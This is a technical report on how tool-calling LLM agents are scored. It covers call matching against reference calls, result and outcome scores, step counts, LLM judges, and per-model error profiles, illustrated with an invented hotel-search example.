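# Scoring tool-using agents: correct calls, good results and number of steps

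## What a tool-using agent does and what can be scored

A tool-using agent is a large language model that answers requests by calling functions, such as a web search, a database query or a payment service. The model produces only text. Other programs run these functions and return the results, and the model continues from there until it can reply to the user. Companies define "agent" differently. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, which depends on whether the model directs its own process and tool use. The difference matters little for scoring, which is concerned with how well the model chooses which functions to call and what arguments to give them.

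Evaluators can check the call the model wrote, the quality of what the tool returned, or whether the user got what they asked for. They can also measure how much work the run took. These measures disagree often enough that a figure labelled "tool-use accuracy" means little unless the reader knows which one it refers to.

### How a tool call works

Suppose a user asks for a quiet hotel in Lisbon from 3 to 5 June 2027 for at most 150 euros. Everything in this example is invented, including the four runs described below. The agent has one tool, a function named `search_hotels`.

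Before the model writes anything, it receives the tool's schema, which is the declaration of the function's parameters, their types, and which of them a call must include. A schema in the format of OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company's guide for developers, also carries a description in plain language of when to use the function. For the hotel search the parameters are these:

| Parameter | Type | Required |
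|---|---|---|
| `city` | text | yes |
| `check_in`, `check_out` | text, written year-month-day | yes |
| `max_price` | number, in euros | yes |
| `quiet` | true or false | no |
| `query` | free text | no |
| `sort_by` | name of a sort order | no |

The schema enters the model's input together with the user's message, so it takes up context and costs money like any other text. The model then either replies in prose or writes a tool call, a short structured request that names the function and gives a value for each argument:

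`search_hotels(city="Lisbon", check_in="2027-06-03", check_out="2027-06-05", max_price=150, quiet=true)`

No search has taken place yet. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own". The developer's program reads the call, runs the search, adds the returned list of hotels to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The model then either writes another call, which repeats the cycle, or gives its final answer. It sees only the schema for `search_hotels` and the returned results, not the code, so it can't tell whether `quiet=true` selects hotels by measured street noise or by a box that the owner ticked.

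Many systems check a call before running it. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) describes a loop in which the model proposes an action, and the tool runs only after a validator has checked that action against the schema and any other rules. OpenAI's strict mode enforces the schema earlier, while the model is writing the call. It also requires developers to mark every parameter as required, so an unused optional parameter such as `query` appears in the call with the value `null`. A scorer that doesn't account for this will count it as an extra argument.

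A call can fit its schema and still fail. If the schema declares `check_in` only as text, "3 June" fits, but the search service rejects it. The developer's program can return the error message to the model as the result of the call. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes this for a missing parameter. The program returns an error flag and an explanation, and Claude, Anthropic's model, retries with corrections two or three times before apologising to the user. A run can therefore still succeed after a failed call, though the failed call stays in the record.

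Engineers call the program that drives this loop the agent harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that an agent's score measures the harness and the model working together. The same model can therefore score higher or lower depending on the quality of the harness. In *Beyond Task Success*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran 27 models through a single harness, with the same 27 tools and the same starting conditions for each task, so that differences in behaviour were easier to trace to the models.

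### Turn, round, step and trajectory

A *turn* is one user message and everything the agent does before its reply. A *round* is one generation by the model, which may contain any number of tool calls, including none. A *step* is one tool call, whether or not it succeeds. The *trajectory* is the full record of a run: messages, calls, returned results and final answer. If the model searches once, reads the results and replies, the run has one turn, two rounds and one step.

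The number of rounds can differ from the number of steps because a model can write several calls in one generation. Liu and colleagues count calls and generations in the same way, leaving out the call that submits the answer. In one of their examples, four models audited 32 receipts and all four succeeded. GPT-6.1 Sol combined the receipts into four sheets and used 14 calls in 12 rounds. GPT-6.1 Terra used 50 calls in only 9 rounds, including 32 separate text-recognition calls that it sent in two rounds.

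Rounds can also be hard to see from outside. When the provider runs the tool on its own servers, as Anthropic does for web search, one request to the provider may set off several searches before any response arrives, so counting requests can undercount the rounds.

None of this vocabulary is standard. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026) defines a turn as this report does, but in *PACT* (2026) a turn is one piece of reasoning plus one tool call. In *User-Oriented Multi-Turn Dialogue Generation with Tool Use at scale* (2026), the turn count includes user messages, assistant responses, and tool invocations and outputs. In *ClawMark* (2026), a benchmark of simulated office work, a turn is a whole working day, during which the agent may make many calls. A "five-turn task" could therefore mean five tool calls or five simulated working days.

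The meaning of "step" can also vary within one paper. *Divergent Paths* (2026) analyses logs of three models on multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test of tool calling. For Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2, each tool call is a separate step. For GPT-5-mini, all the calls from one generation form a single step. Four calls generated together would therefore count as four steps for DeepSeek-V3.2 but one for GPT-5-mini, so the lengths of these trajectories aren't directly comparable across models. τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, avoids this problem because the agent can make at most one call at a time.

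For a run with one call per round, *PACT* gives a compact notation for the trajectory:

$$\tau = (u_1, a_1, o_1, \dots, u_T, a_T, o_T, y)$$

Here $u_t$ is the model's reasoning before call number $t$, $a_t$ is the call, $o_t$ is what the tool returned, and $y$ is the final answer. The model writes all of these except $o_t$.

### Call, result and outcome

A *call score* measures whether the model chose the right tool and arguments in $a_t$, regardless of what the tool returned. Benchmarks usually compare $a_t$ with a reference call, which is the call, or set of accepted calls, recorded as correct. In the hotel example, the reference call is the one printed above, with `quiet=true`.

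A *result score* rates $o_t$, here the list of hotels. It needs a relevance label for each hotel, which is a yes-or-no or graded judgment of how well that hotel meets the request. Some result scores, of which nDCG is the best known, also give less credit to good items far down the list. The model is only partly responsible for this score, because it chose the arguments but the search service matched and ordered the hotels. Depending on the search service, the list can be poor even if the call was correct, or good even if the call was flawed.

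An *outcome score* measures whether the final result of a run met the user's request. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent's trajectory may end with a message that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A hotel recommendation leaves no such record, so the scorer has to judge the answer itself. An outcome score can be disputed even when there is a database to check. On one flight-booking task in τ²-bench, Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and failed the test as written, although Anthropic considers its solution better for the user.

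The number of steps describes the whole trajectory and doesn't by itself show whether any part of it was good. But it does show differences that an outcome score misses. On one task in Liu and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash both get full marks for the outcome, but GPT-6.1 Sol reached the right answer in 3 steps and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took 15.

Benchmarks have moved from scoring calls towards scoring outcomes, though some still score calls. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the change from early tests of whether a model could write a valid call, to tests of whether it could finish a task with tools (such as repairing real software in SWE-bench), to environments such as WebArena and τ-bench, where websites or databases change as the agent acts. One reason for the change is that success on calls predicted too little.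 According to *Agent-Reflex* (2026), a model can score near the ceiling on one of the Berkeley leaderboard's simpler categories and still fail its multi-turn tasks. The other reason is that agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers did not foresee, which led Anthropic to regard checks for a fixed sequence of calls as too rigid. *E-Bench*, published in July 2026, accordingly gives credit only when the final state of the database matches the expected one. *MCPAgentBench* (2025), published only seven months earlier, counts a task as finished if and only if the agent's set of calls is identical to the reference set.

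### Four runs of the hotel search

Three hotels in the invented search service are relevant to the Lisbon request, with grades of 3, 2 and 1 from best to worst. Every other hotel has grade 0. Each call returns five hotels, and repeating the same call returns the same list. The model receives names, prices and descriptions, but not the grades, which only the scorer uses. The table shows the grades of the hotels in each returned list, from top to bottom.

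| Run | Calls, in order | What came back | Hotel recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reference call | [0, 1, 0, 3, 2] | Grade 3, fourth on the list |
| B | Reference call with `query="quiet street"` in place of `quiet=true` | [3, 2, 0, 1, 0] | Grade 3, first on the list |
| C | 1. Call with a malformed date<br>2. Reference call<br>3. Reference call with `sort_by="noise_score"` added | 1. Error<br>2. [0, 1, 0, 3, 2]<br>3. [3, 2, 1, 0, 0] | Grade 3, first on the last list |
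| D | Reference call | [0, 1, 0, 3, 2] | Grade 0, first on the list |

In run A, the model writes exactly the call that the benchmark's authors intended. The service lists the best hotel fourth, and two of the hotels above it are useless. The model finds the best one by reading the whole list.

In run B, the agent puts what the user wants in the free-text field instead of using the parameter meant for it. The call returns a better list than the reference call does, with the two best hotels at the top.

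In run C, the service rejects the date in the model's first call. The model corrects the date and makes the reference call. Although the best hotel is already on the resulting list, the model searches again and asks for the results sorted by noise. This search returns the best list of any run, with all three relevant hotels first and in the right order. The run has one turn, four rounds and three steps, one of which failed.

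Run D matches run A until the answer. The model makes the same call and gets the same list, but it recommends whichever hotel is listed first, and that hotel doesn't fit the request.

Which of the four is best depends on who is judging. The user has no reason to choose between A, B and C, since all three end with the same hotel. A company that pays for each search would rather avoid C. Somebody building a page that shows the list directly to customers would care most about the order of the hotels, and would prefer C's last list to B's, and B's to A's. A scorer who only compares calls with the reference would rate D equal to A, and above B unless the accepted set also includes the free-text version.

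## Scoring one call: tool, arguments and the choice not to call

A call score depends only on what the model wrote, so a scorer can grade thousands of calls without running any tool. The score can also show where a call went wrong if the scorer checks the choice of tool before the arguments. If the model called the wrong tool, such as a weather service, there is no need to check whether the price limit is right.

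### The checks in order

The table lists six checks, each with a response that fails it. The examples assume the hotel agent also has a tool named `search_flights`.

| Check | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Does the call parse? | `search_hotels(city="Lisbon", check_in=` and nothing more |
| Does the tool exist? | `find_hotels(city="Lisbon", ...)` |
| Is it the right tool? | `search_flights(city="Lisbon", ...)` |
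| Are the required arguments there, with the right types? | No `check_out`, or `max_price="cheap"` |
| Are the values right? | `max_price=1500` |
| Should there have been a call at all? | A hotel search after the user writes "Thanks, that's all" |

The check on whether to call a tool at all logically comes before the checks on tool and arguments. It needs its own test items, because a request that has a reference call can't show whether the model would have refrained from calling a tool when none fitted.

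Few calls fail to parse. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) breaks down the errors of three fine-tuned models on 200 Berkeley requests that each need several calls. At most 2% of any model's outputs failed to parse. Depending on the model, 5.5% to 36% had the wrong number of calls, and another 7% to 10% had the right number but a mismatch somewhere, usually in a value. Some scorers repair bad syntax before scoring. *CallNavi, A Challenge and Empirical Study on LLM Function Calling and Routing* (2025) describes a pipeline that asks a model to repair the broken text, then scores the structure (functions and parameter names) separately from an exact match of everything. A call with broken syntax could therefore get full marks from this pipeline but zero from a scorer that makes no repairs.

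A model can call a tool it wasn't given because it learned about that tool in training. In *Agent Seer*, Karumuri, Vemula and Pegna (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite write test scenarios from tool schemas, including the expected calls. For Git, the version-control program, it wrote calls to `fetch`, `revert` and `filter-repo`. All three are real Git commands, but none was in the schemas it had received. Such calls were rare, at 3 out of 893.

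Choosing the right tool is harder when other available tools are similar. *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling* (Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor, 2025) added about three related tools to each of 200 Berkeley items, and the scores of nine models fell by 1 to 8%. When asked for Manchester United's ranking in the Premier League, one agent called a function that returns the whole league table instead of the one that returns a single team's position. That call fails on the call score, although the user could presumably have found the answer in the table.

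### Matching by syntax tree

The best-known way to automate these checks is to compare abstract syntax trees, the method used in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025), which scales to thousands of functions. A syntax tree is the structure that a compiler builds from program text. For a tool call, it has the function name at the top and a branch for each argument, ending in the argument's value. The tree leaves out spacing and punctuation, and the scorer looks up each argument by name.

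Inspect Evals' *BFCL* reproduces a complete test item. A user says that a die lands on six 60% of the time and asks for the odds of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The only available tool is `calc_binomial_probability`, which requires the number of trials `n` and the number of successes `k`, both whole numbers, and the probability of success `p`. The reference call is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`.

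Many arguments have more than one acceptable value, so the benchmark's authors write a list for each. Let $f$ be the function that the model named, $P$ the set of parameters it filled in, and $v_p$ the value it gave to parameter $p$. The reference consists of the correct function $f^*$, a set of parameters $P^*$, a list $A_p$ of accepted values for each of them, and the set $O$ of parameters that the model may leave out. The match is then

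$$\text{match} = \mathbb{1}[f=f^*]\cdot\mathbb{1}[P\subseteq P^*]\cdot\mathbb{1}[P^*\setminus P\subseteq O]\cdot\prod_{p\in P\cap P^*}\mathbb{1}[v_p\in A_p]$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The call must name the right function, add no parameter that the reference lacks, omit none that it needs, and give every argument an accepted value. One failure makes the whole product zero. The checker also applies rules for types: according to *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025), true-or-false values must match directly and lists must match in order.

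Whether an argument belongs in $O$ depends on the request as well as the schema. `quiet` is optional in the `search_hotels` schema, but the Lisbon user asked for a quiet hotel, so a call that omits `quiet` and puts nothing in its place ignores part of the request.

Run A makes the reference call and scores 1. Run B omits the reference argument `quiet` and fills in `query`, which the reference doesn't use. B's call is a sensible way to ask for a quiet hotel, but two factors are zero, so it scores 0, the same as if it had searched in Madrid.

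Partial credit doesn't solve this. *Granite-Function Calling Model* (2024) reports F1 scores for parameter names and values. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's arguments that are in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's arguments that the model supplied). B's precision and recall are both four out of five, so its F1 is 0.8. A call that matches the reference except for "Madrid" in place of "Lisbon" also has four of five arguments right and gets the same score.

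The leaderboard's single-turn categories differ in how many tools the model can choose from and how many calls it has to write. "Simple" items offer one function, "multiple" items offer several but need only one call, and "parallel" items need two or more independent calls. A fourth category combines several functions with several calls. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) also lists "live" versions of these categories, which use requests from real users. Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, the project's software package page, shows that later versions added multi-turn tasks, web search and memory, which need other kinds of checks.

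Parallel calls can come in any order. *Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the leaderboard in which a user wants the sales tax on purchases in Chicago, Sacramento and Portland. The three calculations are independent, so all six orders are correct. The scorer therefore matches the model's calls to the reference calls regardless of order. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) restates the Berkeley rules in a prompt for an LLM judge and requires the number of calls to be the same in both sets. An item passes only if every pair matches. If a model gets each call right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will pass 86% of items with three calls. A lower score on parallel items therefore doesn't prove that parallel calls are harder for the model.

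### How often a sensible call fails

Agarwal and colleagues needed reliable verdicts on single calls because they were building a program that picks the cheapest model likely to get a given call right. When they went through the calls that the Berkeley checker had rejected, they found five recurring problems:

- The model lists the same items in a different order. One model searched for books with the keywords "haunted house" and "mystery", and the reference had them the other way round.
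- The model leaves out an argument whose default is the right value. In one item the reference had `page=0`, and the tool's description gave 0 as the default, but the checker doesn't read descriptions.
- Text differs in capitals, spacing, punctuation or the format of a timestamp.
- An argument is itself an object with named fields, a type that the checker doesn't recognise.
- The reference contains a list of lists, which can mean either several acceptable lists or one nested list.

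They wrote a more tolerant checker and ran it and the original Berkeley checker on the same outputs from GPT-5.3-chat. On 2,351 single-turn Berkeley items, the score rose from 84.13% to 86.73%, a small correction but enough to reorder models with close scores. The original checker did much worse on other datasets. With the tolerant checker, the score rose from 43.99% to 88.46% on Glaive, a large set of function-calling conversations, and from zero to 53.16% on ConFETTI, a conversational benchmark. The Berkeley checker works tolerably on its own items, but anyone who uses it for a different set of tools should read a sample of the rejected calls before trusting the score.

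Rewording the requests exposes the same weakness. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor used Llama 3.1 70B to paraphrase their 200 Berkeley requests, and one of them read 50 of the paraphrases and found no change in meaning. Match scores fell by 8 to 19%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score dropped from 0.915 to 0.845, and Granite 3.1 8B's from 0.945 to 0.770.

Most of this drop came from the scoring. One request asked about the humidity in "Miami,Florida", and the paraphrase changed this to "Miami,FL", so models wrote "Miami, FL". The scorer marked this wrong because it accepted only "Miami", "Miami, Florida" and "FL". Mismatched argument values like this accounted for 70 to 90% of the errors.

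The models come from the January 2025 leaderboard, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current models. The cause is less dated, because a better model that copies "Miami, FL" from the user will still fail the same way until the list changes. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (October 2026) still cites the study as related work, but it tests changes to a tool's interface and keeps the wording of requests fixed.

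With spoken requests, more of the drop in scores reflects real mistakes. *BFCL Audio* adds noise, accents and stumbles to about 6,200 spoken tasks, and noise lowered even the best system's score by about 10%. If an assistant hears "Boston" when the user said "Austin", it will book the wrong flight, so the call should be marked wrong.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is a longer list of accepted values. Adding "Miami, FL" takes seconds, but noticing that it's missing takes much longer. For *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), three experts spent a total of 89 hours reviewing 496 runs from four benchmarks, or nearly 11 minutes per task, which gives some idea of how long careful checking takes. They disagreed with the Berkeley verdict on 40 of 200 tasks. That isn't an error rate for single calls, since the Berkeley failures that the paper examines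 in detail are all from multi-turn tasks.

No list can cover every acceptable free-text value. The model in run B could have written "quiet area" or "no street noise" just as well. Scorers therefore compare strings more loosely. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* uses a scorer that converts both values to a standard form before comparing them. Agarwal and colleagues also accept strings of several words if a small language model rates them as similar enough (threshold 0.85). *CONFETTI* (2025), which introduced the conversational benchmark mentioned above, gives graded credit for text and all-or-nothing credit for other types. *CallNavi* leaves free-text arguments out of the strict comparison.

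Looser rules accept more wrong values, because two phrases can be similar overall but differ in the one word that matters. None of these rules would accept run B either, because they all compare two values of the same parameter, and in run B the agent expressed the user's wish through a different parameter. Accepting B would require adding a second complete reference call.

A scorer can instead run the model's call and the reference call and compare the results. This works well for the die. The call `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=15, p=0.4)` computes the chance of 15 rolls that aren't sixes, which is the same probability as in the reference call, about 0.0013. Comparing results correctly passes this call, even though its arguments don't match the reference.

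It works badly for the hotel search. Run B returns a better list than the reference call does, so an exact comparison fails it. A weaker test that checks only the response's structure would pass B, but it would also pass the search in Madrid. Xu and colleagues, whose PluginEval benchmark appears below, also check the returned content when they build their reference calls.

Running calls also requires tools that are available and give the same answers from one day to the next, and a call that books a room or moves money can't run against the live service. Agarwal and colleagues ruled out running calls for most of their data because the calls went to thousands of different services, many of them private.

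The remaining option is to have an LLM judge whether the call is equivalent to the reference. Agarwal and colleagues tried this for labelling calls but gave it up because it was expensive, its verdicts varied, and it often passed calls with subtly wrong values. *Notation Matters* (2026) cites the cost and variance of LLM judges as reasons to prefer the Berkeley matcher.

LLM judges are least stable when they also write the scoring criteria. The judge in the benchmark LiveMCPBench writes a new list of key points for each task on every run. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the benchmark 23 times with the same agent and the same 95 tasks, and the score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. The agent's behaviour also varied between runs, so it is unclear how much of the spread came from the judge.

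*PluginEval* (Xu, Julius and colleagues, 2026) limits that freedom by tying the judge to the reference. The benchmark, published in August 2026, consists of requests in Chinese and uses GPT-5.2 as the judge. The judge receives the request, the model's calls and human-verified reference calls. It pairs calls by exact tool name and sets aside any pair in which one side has no arguments. For each remaining pair, it decides whether the two sets of arguments mean the same thing given the request. It can accept aliases and different formats, but it can't add requirements of its own. It is also strict about time, so a range of dates doesn't match a single date. Such a judge could well accept run B, since `query="quiet street"` and `quiet=true` express the same wish.

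Three human reviewers checked 300 of this judge's verdicts and agreed with 94.3%, 96% and 97% of them. These rates somewhat overstate the judge's reliability, because the sample included 50 missed calls and 50 spurious calls, which a scorer can detect by comparing tool names. All three reviewers confirmed every one of those. On the other 200 verdicts, where the judge had to assess arguments, agreement was between 91.5% and 95.5%. On the 100 calls that the judge had marked as parameter errors, it was between 88% and 93%. The judge is accurate enough to show what kind of mistake a model tends to make, but not to rank two models whose scores differ by one point.

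### Cascading penalties

A judge can also give separate marks for each aspect of a call, but one mistake can then affect several marks. Karumuri and colleagues give six marks for arguments: completeness, name, value, type, format and relevancy. If a parameter name is wrong or a required parameter is missing, the judge also gives zero for value, type and format. A wrong value also lowers the marks for type, format and relevancy.

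Suppose the model writes `is_quiet=true` where the tool expects `quiet=true`, but gets everything else right. Without the cascade, it loses only the mark for the name and scores 5/6, or 0.83, for its arguments. With the cascade, it keeps only the marks for completeness and relevancy, and scores 2/6, or 0.33. The call's overall score is the average of this argument score and the marks for judging whether a tool was needed and choosing the right one. If both of those marks are perfect, the call scores 0.78 with the cascade and 0.94 without it.

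The argument for the cascade is that a value passed under the wrong name is useless, however well the model formatted it. Without the penalty, a call that can't work would get a nearly perfect score. The drawback is that the marks for type and format then also depend on names. A low mark for type may mean that the model writes numbers as text, or only that it gets names wrong. Karumuri and colleagues also enforce the cascade through instructions in the prompt, so it applies only when the judge follows them. Recording the raw marks and applying the penalties in code would avoid both problems.

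Their main finding probably doesn't depend on these details. The scores cover 391 records of calls that Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite wrote into its test scenarios. The decision whether to call a tool was perfect in 98% of records and the choice of tool in 77%, but the arguments were perfect in only 42%. Wrong argument values were by far the most common fault. The original judge found them in 240 records, and a second judge from another company, Qwen3.5-122B, found them in 252.

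### Choosing not to call

A model can do well on every check so far and still call tools when it shouldn't. The Berkeley leaderboard tests for this with requests that none of the available functions can serve, and the model passes if it makes no call. Given one such request, "Find out about traffic laws in Texas," a model in *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* called `lawsuit_search`. The three models in that paper made unwanted calls on 17, 11 and 6 of 240 such requests, and in each case the tool's name or parameters resembled the request.

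A model that never called anything would get full marks on this test, so the leaderboard also has items for which some function is relevant. *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) explains that a model passes these by making a relevant call, even if the parameters are wrong. The names of the two tests can mislead anyone comparing old and new results. Today "irrelevance" is the test with no suitable function, and "relevance" tests whether the model is willing to call a relevant one. *ChatGLM* (2024) and *Granite-Function Calling Model* use "relevance" for the test with no suitable function, so a high relevance score in those papers means the model refrained from calling.

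Both scores also depend on the harness. Zhu and colleagues ran the leaderboard's items in their own harness and compared the results with the published ones. Qwen3-30B-A3B's relevance score fell from 81.3% to 37.5%, while its irrelevance score hardly changed. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, irrelevance fell from 93.7% to 77.7% and relevance rose from 75% to 81.3%. The relevance figures are all multiples of 1/16, which suggests that the category has only about 16 items, so a few changed answers could change the score a lot.

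### PluginEval's error profiles

PluginEval puts the decision to call and the content of the call into one scheme. Xu and colleagues treat each request $q$ as up to three decisions about a target plugin $t$, a plugin being a tool or small group of tools:

$$f_1(q)\in\{0,1\},\qquad f_2(q,t,d_t)\in\{0,1\},\qquad f_3(q,t,d_t,\mathcal{S}_t)\in\Theta_t\cup\{\bot\}$$

Here $d_t$ is the plugin's description, $\mathcal{S}_t$ its schema and $\Theta_t$ the set of valid arguments. The function $f_1$ returns 1 if the request needs a tool, and $f_2$ returns 1 if this plugin can provide what the user wants. If both are 1, $f_3$ returns the arguments, or $\bot$ if the request lacks the information needed for them. With only the hotel search available, "What is a boutique hotel?" stops at $f_1$ and "Book me a train to Porto" stops at $f_2$. "Find me a hotel in Lisbon for under 150 euros" reaches $f_3$, which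 returns $\bot$ because the user gave no dates.

The benchmark has 3,000 requests covering 63 tools. For 2,500 of them, the positive queries, the model should make one or more calls. The other 500 are negative queries, designed to elicit a call the model shouldn't make. Some negative queries rule out every tool, and others rule out only a particular one. A positive query counts as a success only if the model calls every required tool with correct arguments. The benchmark defines "recall" as the share of positive queries that succeed.

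Every failure goes into one category. A missed call is a positive query on which the model didn't call a tool it needed. A parameter error is a positive query on which the model called the right tools with the wrong arguments. A spurious call is a forbidden call on a negative query. The table gives the results as percentages. The fifth column, which isn't in the paper, gives the parameter errors divided by the share of positive queries on which the model missed no call.

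| Model | Recall | Missed calls | Parameter errors | Parameter errors where no call was missed | Spurious calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2 | 33.7 | 17.1 | 25.8 | 33.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.6 | 14.0 | 18.5 | 21.4 | 29.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.0 | 17.7 | 17.4 | 21.1 | 18.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62.9 | 18.3 | 18.8 | 23.0 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 54.8 | 24.3 | 20.9 | 27.6 | 24.2 |

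GPT-5.4 has the lowest rate of parameter errors of the five models and the most missed and spurious calls. Xu and colleagues conclude that its main difficulty is deciding when to call, and the missed calls support this. But its rate of parameter errors is low partly because the denominator includes queries where it missed the call and so had no arguments to get wrong. It missed a call on a third of the positive queries. On the rest, it got the arguments wrong 25.8% of the time, the second-highest rate of the five. For every model, the most common parameter error was a wrong date or time.

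The results also depend on how many of the queries are hard. A positive query is easy if the model can read the call directly from the query, medium if working out the call takes one step of inference, and hard if it takes two or more. A negative query is hard if a fixed reference model, run several times on it, was wrong every time. The standard mix is 40% easy, 40% medium and 20% hard. Changing it to 60% easy, 30% medium and 10% hard raised recall by 14.7 to 21.2 points, depending on the model.

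The models' recall ranking was the same on both test sets, but their error profiles changed. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate of spurious tool calls of the five models on the first test set, at 33.2%, and the lowest on the second, at 4.2%.

The difficulty mix may not explain the whole rise in recall. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 93.9% of easy positive queries, 65.3% of medium ones and 10.8% of hard ones. Weighting those rates by the two mixes gives recall of 65.8% and 77.0%, a rise of 11 points, but the paper reports a rise of nearly 15. The positive queries may have a different mix from the set as a whole, or the easier set may contain easier requests within each level.

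## Scoring a task that takes many calls

To book a trip, an agent might search for flights, search for hotels and reserve a room, and it can't reserve the room until the hotel search has returned a result. A scorer can check each call against its reference, as it would for a single call, but someone has to decide whether the order of the calls matters, how much a wrong call lowers the score, and whether extra calls lower it too. Alternatively, the scorer can ignore the calls and check what the run changed.

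### Comparing sequences

Suppose the hotel agent also has the tools `search_flights` and `book_hotel`, and the reference sequence for a trip is to search for flights, search for hotels, then book the hotel. *RS-Claw* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares such sequences in three ways, taken from the Earth-Bench benchmark. Its agent uses 104 tools to answer questions about satellite images.

- *Any order* is the share of reference tools that the agent called at some point. Repeated calls to a tool count once.
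- *In order* is the share of reference tools that the scorer finds when it goes through the agent's calls from first to last, allowing other calls in between.
- *Exact match* is the share of positions at which both sequences name the same tool, counting only up to the first difference.

| The agent's calls | Any order | In order | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| flights, hotels, book | 1 | 1 | 1 |
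| flights, hotels, hotels, book | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| hotels, flights, book | 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| book, flights, hotels | 1 | 2/3 | 0 |

The last two rows get the same result on all three scores. Searching for hotels before flights does no harm, because neither search needs the other's result, but booking a room before seeing any hotels is a serious mistake. To distinguish these cases, the reference would have to record which calls depend on which, instead of only listing the calls.

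These scores depend only on tool names. Run C calls `search_hotels` three times where the reference calls it once, so it gets 1 on all three scores, even though its first call has a malformed date. A fourth Earth-Bench score also requires the right arguments and stops counting at the first mismatch. Run C gets 0 on that score because of the malformed date, although its second call matches the reference call.

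Following the reference closely doesn't guarantee a right answer. With all 104 tools listed in the prompt, DeepSeek-V3.1 called on average 77% of the reference tools and GPT-5 called 67%. But GPT-5 answered 66% of the questions correctly, and DeepSeek-V3.1 only 49%. The other of the two test modes shows the same reversal.

Something similar happened within one model. RS-Claw first shows the agent summaries of five groups of tools and lists the tools in a group only on request. A variant that listed every tool name from the start helped Qwen3-32b find the reference tools. Its any-order score rose from 50% to 58% and its in-order score from 32% to 43%, but its accuracy fell from 33% to 26%. According to the paper, the longer list left the model less room to reason. The drop was about 17 questions, so some of it may be due to chance.

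### Strict and proportional credit

*UniToolCall* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) converts seven public benchmarks to one format and describes two rules for turning matched calls into a score. The strict rule gives the whole task zero if any call is flawed, while the flexible rule gives it the share of its calls that are correct. The paper applies both rules to single turns and to whole conversations. The strict rule is harsher on whole conversations, especially long ones, because they have more calls that can go wrong.

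The flexible rule divides by the number of calls the agent made. On its own, this would give full marks to an agent that made one correct call out of four and stopped. Liang and colleagues therefore fill in each missing call with an empty one that counts as wrong. If $P$ is the agent's set of calls and $G$ the reference set, the score works out as

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{number of correct calls}}{\max(|P|,\,|G|)}$$

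The agent that stopped after one call now gets 1/4. The formula penalises surplus calls in the same way.

Both rules can produce misleading scores. An agent that makes both searches correctly but books a room in the wrong city still scores 2/3 under the flexible rule. An agent that does everything right but repeats a search scores zero under the strict rule, even though the repeat does the user no harm. The strict rule suits tasks where every call is necessary and an extra call does damage. The flexible rule is more useful to a developer who wants to know how far a failing agent got.

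UniToolCall's "Strict Precision" requires the right tool names and the right number of calls, but ignores arguments. Its "Strict Parameter Accuracy" does check arguments, but it is the share of calls that match exactly, so a run can get partial credit. Run C made three calls instead of one, so it gets 0 on the first measure and 1/3 on the second. The paper's headline result, 93.0% single-turn Strict Precision for a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, therefore measures how well the model chooses tools, not how well it fills in their arguments.

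### Precision and recall over calls

Precision and recall keep missing calls apart from surplus ones. The previous section applied them to the arguments of one call. Here each unit is a whole call:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{|P\cap G|}{|P|},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{|P\cap G|}{|G|},\qquad F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Run C made three calls, one of which is the reference call. Its precision is 1/3, its recall is 1, its F1 is 0.5 and its strict score is 0. The two extra calls lower C's precision equally, although one failed and the other returned the best list of any run.

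Recall is a weak measure on its own because extra calls can raise it but never lower it. An agent that sent 50 different hotel searches, one of them the reference call, would have a recall of 1, but its precision would be 0.02 and its F1 about 0.04.

*EgoBench* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses a recall-style test as half of its main measure. The agent watches a short first-person video, talks to a simulated user and changes a database, for example by adding the cheapest sweet wine to a shopping cart. A run passes this test if it contains every reference call, even if it makes other calls too. Two safeguards limit brute force. The agent may make at most 200 calls per run, and the final database must match the one that the reference calls produce.

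The second safeguard catches an extra call that puts a second bottle in the cart. Neither safeguard does much to limit extra lookups. The human reference runs take at most 50 calls, so the cap leaves room for at least 150 more.

The models make many calls that aren't in the reference. Gemini-3.1-Pro, the best of the eight tested, made between 66% and 71% of the reference calls, depending on how the simulated user behaved. But only 8.4% of its own calls were reference calls (its precision), which gives an F1 of 15%. No model's precision reached 9%. The other calls weren't necessarily useless. The reference lists only the key calls, so a sensible look at a second product lowers precision, as does every repeated call.

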